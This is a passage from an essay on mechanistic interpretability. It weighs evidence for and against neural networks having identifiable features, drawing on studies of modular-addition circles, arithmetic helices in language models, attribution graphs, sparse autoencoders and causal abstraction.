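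The researchers could also follow the variables through training. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the network's scores on both the training pairs and the test pairs stayed flat. Meanwhile, deleting the five circles did more and more damage to its answers on the training pairs, because the network was gradually replacing memorized answers with the method that uses circles. Someone who saw only inputs and outputs would have missed this change.

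The claim that networks have no separate features is false for this network. Ramsey, Stich and Garon couldn't match any part of their network to a particular sentence, but here each circle has its own directions, and 433 of the 512 hidden units mostly follow a single circle. Robin Hill's claim about names fits this network better. She saw no reason for a machine to use our categories, and nobody would have listed "the cosine of 14/113 of a turn" among the steps of an addition. But researchers found it, and anyone who remembers some trigonometry can understand it.

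We still have to choose where to start measuring the angles on each circle, because nothing in the network determines it. A different starting point would change the cosines and sines but not the circle or the answers.

This result took a great deal of manual work on a network with one simple task. The explanation applies to that particular network, and other networks may do the same task differently. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, a later paper on larger models, describes an alternative method called the "Pizza" algorithm that some small transformers use. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can produce a different mechanism.

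Researchers can also miss a feature by looking for the wrong thing. When they analyzed networks that multiply on a clock, they used the same kind of circles and found that almost every frequency was active, which suggested a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the mess came from the analysis. Its solution is to write each number as a power of some fixed number. On a clock with seven hours, the powers of 3 are

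3⁰ = 1, 3¹ = 3, 3² = 2, 3³ = 6, 3⁴ = 4, 3⁵ = 5.

To multiply 2 by 6 modulo 7, we can write them as 3² and 3³ and add the exponents to get 3⁵, which equals 5 modulo 7. Direct multiplication gives the same answer, since 12 is 5 more than 7. When the researchers placed these exponents on circles instead of the original numbers, only a few frequencies stood out. Before this, the multiplication network would have looked like good evidence for the critics.

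### Circles in language models

The 113-hour network may have learned tidy variables only because it was trained on a single tidy task. Language models learn from ordinary text, and sums are a tiny part of it. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three of these models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which each have between six and eight billion weights. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama got 98% right, and the other two got about 80%.

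The researchers found that the models represent a number by its position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On the circle that repeats every 10, for example, 7, 17 and 27 share a point, so a number's position there gives its last digit. Its position on the circle that repeats every 2 shows whether it is odd or even. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a spring, and the researchers call the whole arrangement a helix. Describing a number's position takes nine values, one for the line and two for each circle.

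The researchers tested whether the models use the helix by patching it into their activations. For example, when GPT-J is working on 30 + 5, they replace its activations for 30 with the values that the helix gives for 12, and measure how much the score of "17" rises. Copying in the real activations from the other sum raised the score by an average of 8.34 points at the best layer, over many pairs of problems. The helix raised it by 7.21. A standard method of compressing data to nine numbers, which makes no assumption about circles, raised it by 6.13, and a fit with ordinary powers of the number raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the method doesn't work with just any curve.

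In GPT-J, a few components copy the helices for the two numbers to the end of the problem. Layers 14 to 18 mostly build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 mostly turn that helix into an answer.

The researchers call this the Clock algorithm, after the method Nanda and colleagues found, but they did not observe the models using the trigonometric identities. They observed the helices for a and b going in and the helix for a + b coming out, and they say that neither they nor Nanda and colleagues could isolate the computation in between. The evidence for the variables is therefore stronger than the evidence for the algorithm that connects them.

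Nikankin and colleagues, whom Kantamneni and Tegmark cite, claim instead that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, each in particular neurons, rather than with a definite algorithm. Both accounts could be partly right, since the Clock method may be one of several that a model combines. The helix for the sum had less effect in Llama than in the other two models, although Llama was the best at adding. For some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than the general compression method, which suggests that the models also represent numbers in some other way.

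These circles are easier to name than those in the 113-hour network, because "last digit" is a familiar concept. The models probably have a circle for it because they learned from text full of numbers written in base ten. This supports the idea that a model trained on human writing will pick up some human concepts. But the researchers chose the circle that repeats every 100 partly because they knew that people count in tens, so the match with human notation is partly a result of their choice.

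### From Dallas to Austin

Arithmetic is unusual because researchers can compare a network's method with the many that mathematicians already know. They have no such known methods for most of what a chatbot does. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for intermediate steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small commercial model. In one test, they gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin".

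A person would probably think of Texas first. The model might produce "Austin" through the same step, or it might have memorized the ending of a similar sentence in training.

The researchers trained a second network to imitate part of the model. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has many features (30 million), few of which are active at once, but it learns to reproduce what the model's layers of neurons compute rather than just reconstruct their activations. For a given prompt, the researchers can draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features were active and how strongly each one influenced the others and the answer. They grouped features with similar meanings by hand. For this prompt, the graph led from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" together to "say Austin". It also showed a more direct path from "Dallas" to the answer, so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning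 with a shortcut.

The graph describes the imitation, so the researchers had to test it on Claude itself. They labeled the features before changing their activations. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became weaker and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "capital" features, "Texas" hardly changed. When they suppressed "Texas" and turned on the features for California, which they had found with a sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

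Ramsey and colleagues reported no experiment like this one, in which researchers changed the state but left the request for a capital alone. The result also counters the claim that networks have no features people would name, since the label "Texas" could be used to predict both when the features would be active and what would happen when someone replaced them. If the label had been wrong, like the one taken from the wrong column in the bank database example, the swap would not have produced "Sacramento".

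Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts" they tried, and that even those graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They present their examples as successes and call them a biased sample. The imitation of the original model is imperfect, so each graph includes error nodes that nobody can interpret. The imitation also copies the original model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier words each step draws on, without explaining them.

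The failures in the other three quarters aren't evidence for either side. A method can fail because the prompt has no intermediate steps that people would recognize, or because the second network didn't learn the right features. The researchers had this problem with rhyming poems. In one poem, features for "rabbit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model wrote the line that ended with that word. The researchers found planned words in about half the poems they studied, and couldn't tell whether the model had improvised the others or their tools had missed the plan.

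### Words that a model could say

Researchers have to label the features in attribution graphs after finding them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* instead starts from the words in a model's vocabulary. For each word, its method looks for the direction that makes the model more likely to say that word, immediately or later in the text. Anthropic published the paper in July 2026 with a summary, *A global workspace in language models*.

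The researchers find these directions by calculating slopes, as in training, but these slopes measure how much a word's score would change if the activations in one layer changed slightly. They average the slopes over a thousand passages of text because, in any single passage, a direction might raise the score of "eight" for a reason specific to that passage. This gives each layer a list of directions, one for every word. The researchers call the result the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of slopes.

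One test sentence was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". It doesn't contain the word "spider", but activations in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 were strong along the "spider" direction. The researchers swapped the strengths along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the activations unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated this with 50 questions that had an unspoken middle step, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The swap produced the answer that fits the replacement in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The "spider" direction might already contain a bit of "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To check for this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves. The middle-step swap had to happen earlier in the network than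 the answer swap to work, by about 17% of the network's depth, so the model seems to determine the animal before the number of legs.

In another experiment, researchers tested the same swap on several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital, language and continent in the model's answers to the correct ones for China. This bears on the claim that there is no fact about which features a network has, because the way later steps use a quantity can favor one list of features over another, as with the word vectors for "king" and "queen". If the steps that look up capitals, languages and continents all respond to the same direction, that is a reason to count the direction as one of the network's own variables. The reason is weaker than the example makes it look, because only 76 of 192 such swaps succeeded, and 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. Swaps worked best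 for countries and badly for number words. In most of the failures, the original word had been only weakly active, so the model may represent those concepts in some other way.

These directions never account for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations. The researchers also built directions for concepts by another method, using the model's activations when it was asked to talk about each concept. They split each direction into a part that the lens could express and a remainder. The lens part made up only 6% or 7% of the variation but had far more influence than the remainder on what the model said. When the model had to think of an item from a category and name it, swapping in the lens part for a different item put that item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped.

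The model often doesn't need the part of its internal state that the lens reads. Researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in that part. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. It therefore has the information about the language in at least two forms, one for answering questions and another for writing. A researcher who looks for "the" Spanish feature is assuming that there is only one.

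These results are good evidence that some features have names, but poor evidence about how many do, because the method can find only features that correspond to words, mostly single words. It would miss nameless features even if there were millions. In a separate check with sparse autoencoders, most of the autoencoders' features were not captured by the lens, and many of those deal with grammar and bookkeeping. Such features could still be described, for example as "the length of this line", even if no single word names them.

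Anthropic ran these experiments on its own closed models, so outsiders can't repeat them on those models. They can try the method on open models, however. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which explains the technique for a wider audience, sets out to reproduce a small example this way.

### Networks trained with few connections

In all these cases, the researchers looked for variables in a network that had already been trained. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI changed the training instead, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. In the most extreme models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

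A unit with only a few connections can't easily split a computation with hundreds of others, which encourages the network to represent each variable in its own place. To test this, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text in a program should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while it still did the task well, fixing each deleted part at its average activation. The parts that remained in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

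The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough to describe in full. One neuron is active for any opening quotation mark. A second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the network, a component uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. Deleting the rest of the network leaves the ability to choose the correct closing mark nearly intact, while deleting only the circuit ruins it.

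Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, which depends on whether the list is inside another list. The model detects opening brackets and averages them over the whole text so far. This average falls as the text gets longer, so two opening brackets in 10 symbols give 0.2, but two in 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 given by one bracket in 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. As with networks A and B at (0.5, 0.5), knowing how the network worked inside made it possible to predict its output for an untried input. This time the network was a trained one, although far smaller than any commercial model.

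These models have separate, easily named variables, but producing them took unusual training. Ordinary models with the same ability needed much larger circuits for the same tasks, so how clean a network's variables are depends partly on how it is trained. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) similarly found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in such models could be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

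Gao and colleagues have some early evidence against an argument critics could make, that if researchers have to force a network to have clean variables, ordinary networks may have none. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with simple translations between the activations of the two. When they changed the "type of quotation mark" variable in the sparse model and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark instead of a double one, so it seems to contain the same variable in a more tangled form. A second test, about when a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

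The method requires too much computation for large models, because a sparse model needs between 100 and 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one of the same ability. Even in the small models, concepts in the harder tasks were often spread over several nodes that also did other things. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and analyzed them by hand, which took about a day each. They acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description fits.

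### Patterns that people cannot recognize

So far, every successful search for features has ended with a description that people could understand. That might be because networks mostly use features people can understand, or because researchers stop searching when they find one. Some definitions also require features to be interpretable. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), for example, defines them as "any interpretable properties or characteristics encoded in neurons", which excludes any pattern that nobody could interpret, however much a network relied on it.

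An older experiment with image classifiers shows that such patterns exist. It starts from adversarial examples, images changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that these changes often contain real information about the classes, whereas many researchers had regarded adversarial examples as flaws in the classifiers.

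"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) describes an experiment in which researchers slightly adjusted the pixels of a photograph of, say, a dog until a trained classifier called it a cat. People still saw a dog, but the researchers labeled the picture "cat". They did the same with the rest of their photographs and trained a new network on the results, so every label in its training set looked wrong to a person. They then tested the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels. In one version of the experiment, they always replaced a class with the next one on the list, so that the visible shapes consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still classified about 44% of the ordinary photographs correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among the ten classes.

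The network must have learned to recognize cats from the faint adjustments to its training photographs, because learning from the visible animals would have led it to label dogs as cats. What it learned also worked on unadjusted photographs, so ordinary pictures of cats contain patterns that people can't see but that help to identify cats.

Later that year, the journal Distill published comments on the paper. In one, *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*, Preetum Nakkiran constructed slight changes that fooled a classifier but from which a new network learned nothing useful. Some adversarial examples are therefore only flaws. This limits the paper's conclusion but doesn't overturn it, because the new network did learn something from the original changes.

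This is the best evidence for Hill's view that a classifier need not use the features we would list. It also shows that a classifier can use patterns people wouldn't name but that are still there to be found, since they are stable enough for one network to pass them to another through a set of pictures. But the experiment was about patterns in photographs, and the researchers drew their conclusion from how the networks behaved, so it doesn't show whether a classifier has a separate internal variable for each pattern or mixes them together. To find out, someone would have to look for variables inside the network without relying on a label to recognize them. The Jacobian lens can't do that, because every direction it finds comes with a word.

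## Evidence that features depend on the method that finds them

The Jacobian lens can find only features that correspond to a word. To find other features, researchers often use sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. If those directions are variables the network itself uses, an autoencoder should find little in an untrained network, and two autoencoders trained on the same network should find roughly the same directions. Experiments since 2025 have cast doubt on both expectations and are the critics' best empirical support.

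### Features in a network that has learned nothing

Before training, a network's weights are random numbers, so there is no reason to expect it to contain a variable for Texas or for anything else. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights. They used open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and compared each trained model with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers.

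An autoencoder produces too many directions for people to label, so researchers usually automate the work. One language model reads passages in which a direction is active and writes a description of it. A model then receives new passages with certain words marked and uses the description to judge whether the direction is active on the marked words. The more often it is right, the higher the direction's interpretability score.

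In the largest model tested, the scores for the random versions overlapped with the trained version's. The scores differed more in small models. As a control, the researchers fed the trained model random noise instead of word vectors, drawing fresh noise each time a word appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. The scoring can therefore detect a lack of structure, but it also gave high scores to networks that had never been trained.

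The structure probably comes from the text. A random network scrambles the vector for "coffee", but it starts from the same vector every time and scrambles it with the same weights. Suppose the input is a sum of a few directions:

a = s1 × d1 + s2 × d2

Multiplying it by a table of random weights, W, gives

Wa = s1 × Wd1 + s2 × Wd2.

The strengths stay the same even though the directions have changed, so an autoencoder can still find a direction that is active whenever "coffee" appears. Heap and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation. Another is that random networks themselves make their activations sparser. Toy experiments gave some support to both explanations.

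The trained and random models differed in a way that the scores did not reflect. In the trained models, directions in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as we would expect if they stood for something more abstract. In the random models, most directions stayed tied to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that a high average score is not enough to show that an autoencoder has found something the network learned, not that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models.

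Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, restricted the autoencoder instead of the network. Working mainly with Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, they compared ordinary autoencoders with ones that had some parts fixed at or kept close to random values. The restricted autoencoders scored about as well as the ordinary ones for interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and for using single directions to detect concepts (0.69 against 0.72) or edit the model's answers (0.73 against 0.72).

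One of these versions is less random than it sounds, because its directions could move during training as long as their cosine similarity to their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or more. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. Because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, each direction could be 0.8 times its random start plus 0.6 times a learned direction at right angles to it.

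Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations with known features. They built each activation from about 20 of 3,200 features, each a direction in a 100-dimensional space. When every feature was equally common, TopK autoencoders recovered 99.9% of them. Three other types recovered almost none, although they accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in the activations. In a more realistic test, where some features were far more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other types between 7% and 9%. They found almost exclusively the most common features.

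This result is a problem for anyone who relies on autoencoders, but it gives the critics little support. The researchers had put in all 3,200 features themselves, so the failure to find them shows a limitation of the autoencoders.

### The same network with a different random start

An autoencoder's own weights also start as random numbers, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their seeds. They saw the same activations in the same order. (Belrose is the researcher who argued that neural networks are white boxes.)

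To compare two autoencoders, Paulo and Belrose paired each direction in one with a direction in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if the two directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 45 degrees or less) and the weights that detect the feature met the same threshold. Autoencoders with about 32,000 directions, trained on a small Pythia model, shared 42% of their features. Those with 131,000 directions, trained on Meta's larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Across nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia model with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

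Shared features were easier to describe on average, but some unshared features also had good descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its partner in the other autoencoder was active on short fragments inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder divides up the activations in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the features that the model "truly" uses.

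A later study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the disagreement matters less than one might conclude from these percentages. The researchers trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 directions, on one layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

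In separate tests, the researchers removed some of the stable features from the rebuilt activations, then four times as many unstable ones, because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features did far more damage, both to the rebuilt activations and to GPT-2's predictions of the next word. The unstable features mostly responded to spelling, capital letters and punctuation.

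Gerasimov and colleagues then repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, even though many features still had high interpretability scores. Agreement between seeds can therefore distinguish a trained network from a random one even when features in both have plausible descriptions.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features, which rarely reappeared individually, together occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. The autoencoders seem to have found the same region but represented it with different directions. To check that this could happen, the researchers built artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in a single plane. Autoencoders with different seeds found the 80 almost every time, but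 a typical feature from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs, although all 100 features were equally real. The researchers caution that this does not prove that every unstable feature in GPT-2 arises in the same way.

GPT-2 with a small dictionary is also a fairly easy case, since Paulo and Belrose found less agreement as dictionaries grew. In the GPT-2 experiments, more training reduced the share of unstable features, but only to about 8%, where it levelled off.

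Agreement doesn't prove that the features are right either, because a method can make the same mistake each time. Autoencoders of the older type, which penalize total strength, agreed with one another much more closely than TopK autoencoders did and had almost no unstable features. But they accounted for 83% of the variation in GPT-2's activations, compared with 89% for TopK autoencoders that used about as many directions at a time.

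### Longer and shorter dictionaries

Researchers also have to decide how many directions an autoencoder should have, and the word vectors for "king" and "queen" show why this affects which features it finds. In one version, king was (1, 1) and queen was (2, 0). An autoencoder with only two directions could use one for royalty and one for female. If each direction has length 1, they are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), and

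queen = 1.41 × royalty + 1.41 × female.

The total strength is 2.83. With room for a third direction, the autoencoder could add one just for queens, (1, 0). Then

queen = 2 × (1, 0),

and the total strength is only 2. Both versions rebuild the vector exactly, but the penalty on total strength favors the one with a separate entry for "queen". The longer dictionary has a new feature, although nothing in the word vectors has changed.

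Something similar happens in real models. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* describes an example from Anthropic's earlier work on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. An autoencoder with one million directions had a single feature for San Francisco, one with four million had two, and one with 34 million had eleven.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) tested whether any dictionary could be a complete list of indivisible features. One test inserted directions from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some improved the smaller dictionary, so it must have missed information. Others could replace directions that behaved similarly. Another test trained an autoencoder on the directions of a second autoencoder rather than on a model's activations. Many of those directions were combinations of directions found in smaller dictionaries, as "queen" is a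 combination of "royalty" and "female".

Some researchers define features as units that cannot be broken down further. By that definition, many dictionary entries are not features, but that does not imply that the word vectors contain no information about queens or royalty. Both descriptions are correct, and one is more detailed, just as an atlas can correctly show a country as one shape or as forty provinces. Leask suggests that researchers either look for indivisible units by other methods or choose the dictionary size that suits their task.

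The comparison with an atlas accounts for splitting and merging, but not for the finding from the seed experiments that two dictionaries of the same size can contain different features at the same level of detail.

### Coffee and coffins

Even if every autoencoder found the same directions, their labels could be wrong. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* examined Llama 3.1 8B using autoencoders that other researchers had trained. Each autoencoder covered one of the model's 32 layers and had about 32,000 directions. The researchers first confirmed that the method can work. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on text about coffee in English, German and Japanese. When they increased its strength, the model's continuation of "My favorite drink is" changed from a margarita to coffee.

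Other labels were misleading:

| Automatic label | Layer | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| "references to coffee" | 29 | Also active on "coffin" |
| "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" | 18 | Active on "cup of poison" but not on "coffee" alone |
| "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" | 18 | Also active on "exposure" in photography |
| "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" | 15 | Active on about 97% of all text |

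Researchers found more than 150 features with "coffee" in their labels across the 32 layers, including five in layer 18. For each of those five, they chose ten terms that fit its label especially well, such as "Cold brew" for the one about wine and coffee. The intended feature responded more strongly than the other four in only two of the five sets of terms.

Changing a feature's strength sometimes had unexpected effects. Given the prompt "My favorite sport is", the unaltered model wrote about baseball. A small increase in a tennis feature made the model write about soccer instead, and only a larger increase made it write about tennis.

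The coffin feature is the most famous of these failures, but it is weak evidence that networks lack features. The automatic labelling called it "coffee", probably because most of its examples were about coffee. When the researchers suppressed the feature and asked the model to continue a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words such as "casket". The direction was active on text containing "coff" and influenced the model's use of words containing it. This looks like a real variable that stands for a fragment of spelling, since it passes the tests for whether a network carries information and uses it.

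The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often labels are wrong. They argue that even a few easily found failures are concerning for safety. That seems right if someone plans to use the labels to control a model, because turning off a feature labeled "references to coffee" could unexpectedly change what the model says about funerals.

### Counting explanations of a small network

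Researchers who explain a whole computation rather than a single feature face a similar problem. Networks A and B, worked out by hand earlier, both output yes when exactly one input is on. Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a slightly larger network on the same task, with two hidden layers of three units each, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). The network was small enough for a computer to try every possible circuit and count the explanations that passed the usual tests.

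One common approach is to find a circuit that can do the task alone and then work out what its units compute. Méloux and colleagues removed every possible combination of units and connections, and found 85 different circuits that still gave all the right answers. They then tried to read each unit as a logic gate, such as "both are on". They accepted a reading if the gates' outputs always matched the units' activations, translated into on and off. On average, each circuit had about 536 accepted readings, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

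Network B's circuit can be read in two ways. Its hidden unit h1 is on when only x1 is on, h2 is on when only x2 is on, and the output is h1 + h2. No on-off input turns on both hidden units, but a researcher can set both to 1 by hand, which makes the output 2. The output unit computes "h1 or h2" if she counts 2 as a yes, and "exactly one of h1 and h2" if she counts it as a no. Both readings fit the network's behavior on its four inputs. When several units can each be read in more than one way, the number of readings multiplies.

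We can also build a network with two working circuits by putting the hidden units of A and B side by side, adding the two outputs, and counting any total above 0.5 as a yes. Across the four combinations of the two on-off inputs, the total is 2 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. The answers are still right if we remove either A's hidden units or B's. The network uses both methods, so it is a mistake to ask which one it "really" uses.

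Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. They assign each of the algorithm's variables to a group of units, change a variable in the algorithm, make the matching change in the network, and check whether both give the same output. Méloux and colleagues tried just two algorithms and found 159 ways of fitting them to the network that passed every check, with at least one for each algorithm.

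The median number of explanations found by the first approach rose from 38 to 910,000 as the number of units in each hidden layer rose from two to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models are far larger but also perform far more tasks, so we can't infer from these trends how many explanations one would have. In a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed.

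Méloux and colleagues compared only explanations of the same behavior at the same level, because explanations at different levels can all be true, as with San Francisco and its districts. Choosing the circuit with the fewest parts still did not single out one explanation. They compare this to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that assume different basic quantities but make identical predictions.

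The circuit test checks only whether part of the network can do the task alone, not whether the rest contributes. A stricter test would also require that removing the rest leave the total unchanged. In the combination of A and B, removing either half lowers the total from 2 to 1 when exactly one input is on, so this test would reject each half as a complete explanation and leave only an explanation that includes both. Testing an extra input would also distinguish B's half from the whole network. At (0.5, 0.5), A gives 1 and B gives 0, so the whole network outputs yes and B's half alone outputs no.

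### A translation that does all the work

The mathematical theory behind the second approach is called causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares studying neural networks to studying weather or an economy, where a vast number of small variables interact and researchers look for a simpler description in terms of larger ones. Roughly, an algorithm correctly describes a network if the network's activations can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that matching changes to the two always have matching effects. The theory is meant to keep researchers from giving plausible explanations that are unrelated to what happens inside the network.

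Causal abstraction tests whether a neural network implements an algorithm by looking for a map between the two, and how well the test works depends on which maps it allows. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network matches any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated.

As a simplified case, suppose a network's activations are different for every input. We could then write a huge table that lists, for each input, the network's activations and the values the algorithm's variables would have. To read a variable, we look up the activations and copy the value beside them. To change a variable, we work out which output the algorithm would now give, find activations in the table that lead the network to that output, and put them into the network. The network then matches the algorithm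 perfectly, whichever algorithm we choose. But we filled in the table by running the algorithm ourselves, and we used the network only to find the right row.

Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps, which read a variable as a weighted sum of activations. In the yes-or-no task of networks A and B, this restriction prevents us from reading the answer straight from the inputs. Suppose the rule is to answer yes when w1 × x1 + w2 × x2 is above some threshold t. The answer for (0, 0) is no, so t must be at least 0. The answers for (1, 0) and (0, 1) are yes, so w1 and w2 must each be greater than t. But then w1 + w2 is also greater than t, so the rule wrongly gives yes for (1, 1). Reversing the rule, so that a low sum means yes, fails for the same reason.

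A linear map therefore cannot recover the answer from the inputs, but it can from B's hidden layer, where h1 + h2 is above 0.5 exactly when the answer is yes. An unrestricted map could recover the answer from either, so its success would not show that the network had computed anything. With the linear restriction, the claim that a variable is present in a certain layer can turn out to be false, so a test that supports the claim is informative.

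Limiting how complicated the map can be assumes something about how networks store information, and that assumption can be wrong. Linear probes of the Othello network failed until researchers tested for the right property, which they might never have thought of. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because more complicated maps usually fit better, but there is no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much.

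Researchers who match an algorithm to a trained network can also test the match on an untrained copy with random weights. If the same kind of map also matches the algorithm to the copy, the match probably comes from the map. If it fails on the copy, the original match probably depends on something the network learned. This test wouldn't settle how complicated a map should be in general, but it would catch many of the worst cases.

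### What the experiments justify

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, who distinguished the several uses of "feature", think that many of these problems come from claiming more than an experiment can show. They borrow a ladder of three kinds of question from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is about correlation, such as whether certain activations are common when a model refuses a request. The middle rung is about what happens on average when someone changes those activations. The top rung is about a single case, such as whether a certain change would have made a model refuse a particular prompt that it had answered with harmful advice.

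The answer to a counterfactual question, the top rung, depends on what else we keep the same, even though we can run a neural network again on the same prompt with the change. When we ran network A on (1, 0) and asked what it would have done if its representation of "both inputs are on" had been active, we got −1 if we changed only h2 and 0 if we changed h1 too. We can't determine from the network alone which comparison is right, so we need a theory of how its variables relate to each other.

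In a pilot study, researchers checked 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers against the methods behind them. About half of the claims could be read as saying more than the method supported. For example, a paper might show that changing a circuit affects some behavior and then call it "the" circuit for that behavior, although other circuits could have the same effect. The result depended on how the researchers interpreted verbs such as "encodes". They attribute the problem to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

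Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers claim only what all the explanations that fit their evidence have in common. Under this rule, researchers could claim that the combined network computes whether exactly one input is on, but not that it uses B's method. For GPT-2's unstable features, the rule would exclude most claims about single directions but might allow claims about the region those directions share.

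Others think usefulness matters more than uniqueness. In 2025, Neel Nanda, first author on the clock arithmetic study, and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for a more pragmatic kind of interpretability. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, researchers should choose practical test tasks on which success would bring them closer to their real goal, and judge methods by their performance on those tasks. On this view, two autoencoders with different features could both be worth using if both helped people catch a model's mistakes. The coffee study ends with a similar proposal and compares it to medicine, where regulators approve a drug on evidence of its effects before anyone has traced every molecule it touches.

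Joshi and colleagues accept that such methods have had real successes. For example, concepts extracted from a chess program have helped grandmasters improve. But they argue that success on a test task matters only if it carries over to other situations, and often it does not. Probes built on autoencoder features have failed when the data changed. If several explanations fit the test equally well, someone who relies on one may discover it was wrong only after the model is in use.

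The pragmatic approach is a sensible way to choose tools. It has little bearing on whether networks contain features, because a feature could help predict a model's behavior even if the model didn't use it.

### From "not unique" to "not there"

Critics need a further argument to conclude from these results that there are no features. Two researchers can disagree about what is in a network because nothing definite is there, because more than one thing is there, or because they have divided up the same thing differently. In the made-up examples, we know which explanation is true, and a critic who inferred from disagreement that there are no features would be wrong in every case. The combined network contains both A's method and B's. The word vectors contain royalty and sex whether or not a dictionary has a separate entry for queens. The crowded plane contains 20 features, even though different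 autoencoders gave different results.

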